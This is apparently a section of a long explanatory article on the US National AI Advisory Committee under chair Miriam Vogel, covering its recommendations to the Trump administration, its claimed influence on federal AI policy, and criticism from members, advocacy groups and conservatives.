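Vogel told the meeting that the committee wanted to "commend" Trump and his administration for committing to these issues so early. According to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025), she added that the committee knew many of the new staff, who had been involved with it since it began. She called the recommendations "the start of a dialog with the administration's AI leadership".

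Many of the proposals were familiar, including those on AI literacy, support for workers and better staffing of the initiative office, but members now tied their proposals to executive orders from Trump's first term and put competitiveness first among five general aims. In February 2024, the committee had asked federal police agencies to disclose more about their own use of AI, but its new law enforcement priority was protecting Americans from other people's misuse of it.

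Trump vetoed the act that created the committee, and it became law in January 2021, as the House Science Committee (2026) notes. The draft also wrongly says that he signed it on 20 December 2019.

### How much influence the committee had

A NIST spokesman told Nextgov in 2023 that the president and the initiative office could decide what to do with the committee's advice once they had it. In its impact summary, NAIAC says that Biden's executive order "operationalized" many of its recommendations, and lists eight examples. The second-year report makes the same claim about the order and other executive actions, under the heading "Adoptions to date", and pairs the committee's earlier proposals with matching parts of the order. Both documents are the committee's own account of its influence.

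The order came about five months after the first-year report, so the dates allow for influence. The three clearest cases differ in strength:

- **Research resource.** The order started a pilot of NAIRR, but credited the recommendations of the NAIRR task force. NAIAC's endorsement may have helped, but the plan was not its own.
- **White House council.** The order created a White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' work on AI. NAIAC had proposed a council for emerging technologies generally, and its own report cites earlier calls for a similar body, including the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI. The administration could have taken the idea from any of them.
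- **Chief AI officers.** The order told each agency to name a chief AI officer. NAIAC had pointed out that no law or order required agencies to choose a senior official to lead their AI work, so the match is close. But the recommendation drew on research that Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and committee member, had already published with two colleagues. Officials could have read that research directly.

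The passages on the council and the chief AI officers that NAIAC quotes from the order do not mention the committee. The committee could plausibly have influenced what the order says about chief AI officers, but the agreement between its advice and the order does not prove that it did. Vogel did not claim credit when she discussed Vice President Kamala Harris's work on AI in August 2023. She said the committee had suggested a task force led by the vice president, and called Harris's involvement a good sign.

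The government sometimes acted before the committee gave its advice. For example, the committee recommended how to run the AI Safety Institute in December 2023, a month after NIST had launched it. The clearest claim of direct influence concerns Congress, the audience that Vogel's strict reading left out. The second-year report says that a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, cited NAIAC's work as a foundation.

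Any influence on the executive order was also short-lived, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A week later, the committee asked him to authorise the AI Safety Institute and increase its funding. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact point for companies that want their AI tested. Testing would therefore continue at NIST, as the committee had wanted, but the committee had not proposed the new name or purpose.

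### After Vogel's term

Vogel's term was due to end in April 2025. *Miriam Vogel*, an ASU+GSV Summit biography online by February 2026, says she "served as" chair but gives no end date. She most likely left on schedule with the other members appointed in 2022.

It is unclear who replaced them. The U.S. Department of Commerce had added four members in September 2024, including Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer. If the department reappointed none of the original members and has appointed nobody since, only those four would remain, fewer than the nine the charter requires.

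NIST has since called for nominations to the committee and its law enforcement subcommittee. The notice is undated, but it says members may be asked about subjects in America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. As of late November 2026, NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on 22 July, also invited nominations. It listed no scheduled meetings and told readers to email NIST for the names of current members.

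Trump has meanwhile turned to other advisers. In March 2026, he appointed technology executives including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to his council on science and technology, which will advise on AI among other subjects, Reuters (2026) reported. A separate White House AI task force adopted its charter that October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Neither body legally replaces NAIAC. Its current charter runs until September 2028, and the 2020 act still requires it to report at least every three years.

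## Objections to the committee's approach and the replies

Four of NAIAC's own members and a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy thought the committee asked too little of government, while conservative groups thought it asked too much.

### The four members' statement

The separate statement attached to the first-year report came from Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, Liz O'Sullivan of the AI company Vera, the law professor Frank Pasquale, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. In *Member Perspective*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) welcomed many of the report's recommendations as answers to immediate needs. But they thought the committee should start from values that would outlast any particular technology, because AI changes quickly.

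The four members wanted to take those values from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the White House science office published in October 2022. Its five principles are that AI systems should be safe and effective, not discriminate, protect personal data, come with notice and an explanation, and leave people a human alternative. The first-year report mentioned the Blueprint, but they called the mention "insufficient".

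The NIST framework and a rights-respecting approach differ in how an organisation handles a problem it finds. Suppose an employer's tests show that its hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants twice as often as others. Under the framework, the employer ranks that risk against its other risks and may accept some of it. A rights-respecting approach starts with the applicants' right to equal treatment, which limits what the employer may accept, however much money the software saves. Disability law applies in both cases, but under the framework alone the employer could treat the law as one more risk to manage.

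The four members also doubted that executive orders and agency action could do enough, because AI companies hold so much of the money, data, computing power and talent. They wanted Congress to legislate, starting with basic data privacy, followed by audits and impact assessments that involve the public and lead to redress for people harmed by AI.

They also named gaps in the committee's work, including AI in criminal justice, the effects of human-like AI systems in areas such as care work and public benefits, and protection for low-wage workers whose employers use software to hire, monitor and fire them. They asked for far more public debate, partly so that people could see where the members disagreed.

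The statement is short and leaves open who would carry out the audits and what to do when rights such as privacy and equal treatment conflict.

### Vogel's answer on enforcement

Two days after the date on the statement, a data science student at the Brookings event asked how anyone would enforce limits on AI, other than through lawsuits. Vogel's answer bears on the four members' argument, though she was not replying to them. She said the draft report recommended giving the enforcing agencies enough resources and filling their leadership posts. She called this a first step and said it was as much as the members had agreed on for the first year.

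More money and staff would help where a law exists but nobody enforces it. A civil rights office with no data scientists, for example, will struggle to investigate hiring software. But Congress has not passed a general privacy law for agencies to enforce, and the committee had treated legislation as outside its mandate.

Vogel's views were closer to the four members' than this answer suggests. In 2021 she had asked Congress to require that important AI systems be open to audit. In August 2023 she told Washington AI Network (2023) that most members of Congress knew they could not "shy away" from AI, having missed earlier chances to deal with technology. So the disagreement was partly about what the committee should tell the president, and less about whether the country needed new laws.

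### The October 2023 recommendation

The four members, who made up the committee's working group on rights-respecting AI, took their argument back to the committee in a paper for its meeting of 12 September 2023. In *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) began from the NIST framework, pointing out that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation should accept. If the government adopted the framework, as the committee wanted, it would have to set that level itself. They argued that it could not choose freely because it has a duty to protect civil rights, which have been part of American citizenship since the Civil Rights Act of 1866. Under the framework, organisations should also stop using a system whose risks are unacceptable.

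The paper spoke only for the working group. The full committee followed it in October with a formal recommendation, NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), which asks agencies to take three steps:

1. Set the limit. In areas such as housing, employment, voting and criminal justice, agencies should accept only a level of risk that puts civil rights first. If even the best available technology cannot meet that standard, they may decide not to use AI at all.
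2. Define the harm. Each agency should explain what discrimination by an algorithm looks like in its own field, with examples, and tell private organisations how to reduce it.
3. Build the capacity to investigate. Enforcement agencies need more money and staff, and should consider a specialist office that brings together lawyers, computer scientists, ethicists and social researchers.

The committee thereby conceded the four members' main point about the framework, that managing risk does not protect rights unless someone first decides which risks are unacceptable. The third step also added detail to Vogel's answer at Brookings.

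The recommendation included no request to Congress for new legislation and no plan for public audits or redress. It would reach private companies mainly through guidance and the enforcement of existing civil rights law. It also set no threshold for how large a difference between groups should make an agency stop using a system.

Later federal policy gave the rights-respecting approach more force. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace the Biden administration's memo on agencies' use of AI to the Blueprint. The memo set minimum practices that agencies had to follow before using AI. The Trump administration's memo has the same origins. A statement of rights could therefore shape binding rules without a new AI law, but these rules covered only the government's own use. A guide from the State Department (2025), online by January of that year, showed organisations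 how to combine the NIST framework with checks on human rights.

The members who wrote the statement also gained more say in the committee's work. According to the National AI Advisory Committee's roster, Haven became a co-chair of the working group on rights, trust and safety, and O'Sullivan joined it. Ballantyne co-chaired the workforce group and sat on the law enforcement subcommittee. Pasquale left the committee in February 2024.

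### The Center for AI and Digital Policy's letters

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington nonprofit that trains advocates and compares countries' AI policies, began by supporting the committee's mission. In comments sent on 4 October, it welcomed the Blueprint and asked the committee to propose laws to enforce it (Center for AI and Digital Policy, 2022). It also complained that one week was too short to prepare comments for the next meeting, and that nobody could comment usefully without an agenda.

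A sharper letter followed on 28 October. It accused the committee of breaking the Federal Advisory Committee Act and asked for a formal response by 11 November. The same day, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) filed a freedom of information request for the committee's records. CAIDP's *Transparency Project* (2022) recorded no response from the committee about its compliance by 16 November.

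CAIDP wrote to Vogel again on 3 March 2023 to say that its earlier concerns remained and to set out what it wanted in the first-year report (Center for AI and Digital Policy, 2023). The table compares the main requests in both letters with what happened.

| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Publish the committee's documents | The comments for the October meeting went online after the letter, and minutes of some later meetings followed |
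| Let the public comment on the draft report | The draft went online around the meeting of 25 April 2023, and Vogel said the next day that copy edits were under way |
| Set up the law enforcement subcommittee | Its members' terms began in April 2023 |
| Justify hiring a contractor to write the report, or have members write it | CAIDP's record of the dispute gives no explanation from the committee |
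| Recommend laws to put the Blueprint into effect | The report mentioned the Blueprint, but the four members still found no adequate commitment to rights |
| Support the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies | Vogel said the report proposed the NIST framework as a basis for international cooperation |

The delay in setting up the subcommittee was not only Vogel's doing, because the commerce secretary had to approve its members.

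NIST chose the contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, in July 2022 without competitive bidding. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the contractor's tasks included research, summarizing meetings and drafting the committee's reports, which members would then review and approve. Members therefore had the final decision, but a drafter can still influence which ideas reach them and how those ideas are worded. The contract also included an optional task of helping the government draft a formal request for public comments, which would have met one of CAIDP's demands.

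CAIDP's legal case was mixed. The parts of the act it quotes require a committee to make its documents available for inspection at a single office, and don't mention a website. They let people attend meetings and file statements, but don't expressly give them a chance to comment on a draft report. The complaint about missing meeting records was stronger, because the act requires detailed minutes. That complaint also concerned Vogel directly, since the chair must certify that the minutes are accurate.

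On good practice, CAIDP had a useful comparison in the task force that designed the National AI Research Resource, which invited comments on its interim report for five weeks in 2022 and received 24 responses. The task force also held a public listening session. NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* lists only 14 written comments to NAIAC from October 2022 to October 2023, apart from questions that people sent when registering for the first meeting. Three came from CAIDP, and none were for the April 2023 meeting, where members discussed the draft. Low public interest or short notice could explain these numbers.

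The committee did become more open. In February 2024 it set aside time for public questions at a meeting that people could attend or watch online. It held its listening session with civil rights and disability groups that July, when the first-year report had already been out for a year.

Like CAIDP, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2023) wanted both risk management and rights. In February 2023 it asked the committee to make its work complement both the NIST framework and the Blueprint. The committee made a similar recommendation to agencies that October.

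### Conservative objections

In the summer of 2023, the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation criticized Vogel in *Biden AI Chair Champions Regulation And Mandated Gov Intervention For ‘Inclusivity’*, which quoted an interview she gave to the European New School of Digital Studies on 28 June. Vogel said AI could create "more opportunity, more jobs, more education, more inclusivity", and that government and civil society should "mandate what the expectations are". On content moderation, she said "regulatory pieces" were necessary but that industry had to play a role too.

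The headline is narrower than the quotation, which lists inclusivity as one of four benefits and assigns the task to civil society as well as government. But the article was right that Vogel wanted government to set requirements. Second-hand copies of her words can be inaccurate. For example, the Presidential Prayer Team's *Miriam Vogel, Chair, National AI Advisory Committee* (2023) repeated the quotation three weeks later but replaced "inclusivity" with "diversity".

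The American Accountability Foundation, a conservative watchdog group, made a broader charge in a memo that summer. Its president, Tom Jones, told Fox News that the Biden administration was trying to "rig AI to follow the woke left's rules" in the name of fighting discrimination. He said Biden's technology advisers were academics and activists preoccupied with race, not scientists. In the memo, the group singled out Vogel's appointment and EqualAI's badge programme for executives.

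Some of these claims describe NAIAC poorly. Vogel is a lawyer, but the committee also included computer scientists such as Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University. TheBlaze's *Biden admin plans to 'rig' AI systems with 'woke' ideology* repeated the foundation's claim that the first-year report would "force" companies to adopt "Biden's" risk framework, then quoted the report, which uses the word "encourage". Congress had ordered the framework before Biden took office. The foundation's claim was stronger for government contractors, since the committee suggested that agencies could refuse to buy AI from companies that had not adopted the framework or something similar.

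Whether government should tell companies what fair AI looks like is a serious question. Critics fear that officials will impose contested political views, and that companies will make their products less truthful to comply. Their favourite example is from February 2024, when Google's image generator, asked for an American Founding Father, produced pictures of Black, Latino and Native American men. Google quickly fixed the tool. David Sacks, later President Trump's top AI adviser, said diversity programming had left the AI "incapable of giving you accurate answers", Fortune (2025) reported.

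Neither EqualAI nor NAIAC answered the Daily Caller News Foundation's request for comment, but Vogel's other work suggests a reply. She usually cites products that fail for some people, such as a cancer test that misses more tumours in one group. Fixing that test makes it more accurate, whereas Google's tool produced historically false pictures. Government also has an established role in enforcing laws against discrimination. This reply is weaker where fairness and accuracy conflict, or where people disagree about what is fair. For instance, testing for accuracy can't settle whether an employer must select equal shares of men and women, because that is a political choice.

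Since 2025 the Trump administration has used an executive order to require agencies to buy only AI models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and its AI Action Plan has told NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate from its risk framework, according to Tech Policy Press. The article objects that this treats the tools for reducing bias as a form of bias. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo on buying language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", Lawfare reported. Both administrations have accepted that government may use its purchasing power to influence AI, and the argument is now largely about whose idea of bias should guide it.

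### Industry's place on the committee

The U.S. Department of Commerce first appointed 27 members, 12 of whom worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Anthropic. Another led BSA, a trade association for software companies. Seven members came from universities, six from nonprofits and one from the AFL-CIO. The vice chair was from Google.

There appears to be no published criticism of the balance of NAIAC's membership, or of Vogel for having a conflict of interest as head of EqualAI. The American Accountability Foundation objected to EqualAI's politics, which is a different complaint. Four NAIAC members wanted rights to come before "corporate concerns", but they were writing about national strategy and did not question who sat on the committee.

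The most closely related criticism is of an earlier body, the National Security Commission on AI. Winters (2022) attacked it in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center two weeks before NAIAC's appointments. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and its members included executives of companies that stood to profit from its advice. Winters wanted Congress to fund more expertise inside government, so that officials would depend less on outsiders with conflicts of interest. The article does not discuss NAIAC, but it names the commission's executive director, Yll Bajraktari, who then joined NAIAC.

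At Brookings, Vogel argued for including industry. Ayanna Howard of Ohio State University and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft led the research and development group together. Vogel said that an academic alone would have been "more aspirational than a reflection of reality", because so much AI development happens in companies. People who build AI can also be frank about its limits. Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services told the same audience that even the builders of large language models probably could not explain why a model gave a particular answer.

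Members' employers do not reliably indicate their views. While running an AI company, O'Sullivan signed the call to put rights first. Four of the six people on the later rights, trust and safety group worked for companies, including IBM, Salesforce and Microsoft.
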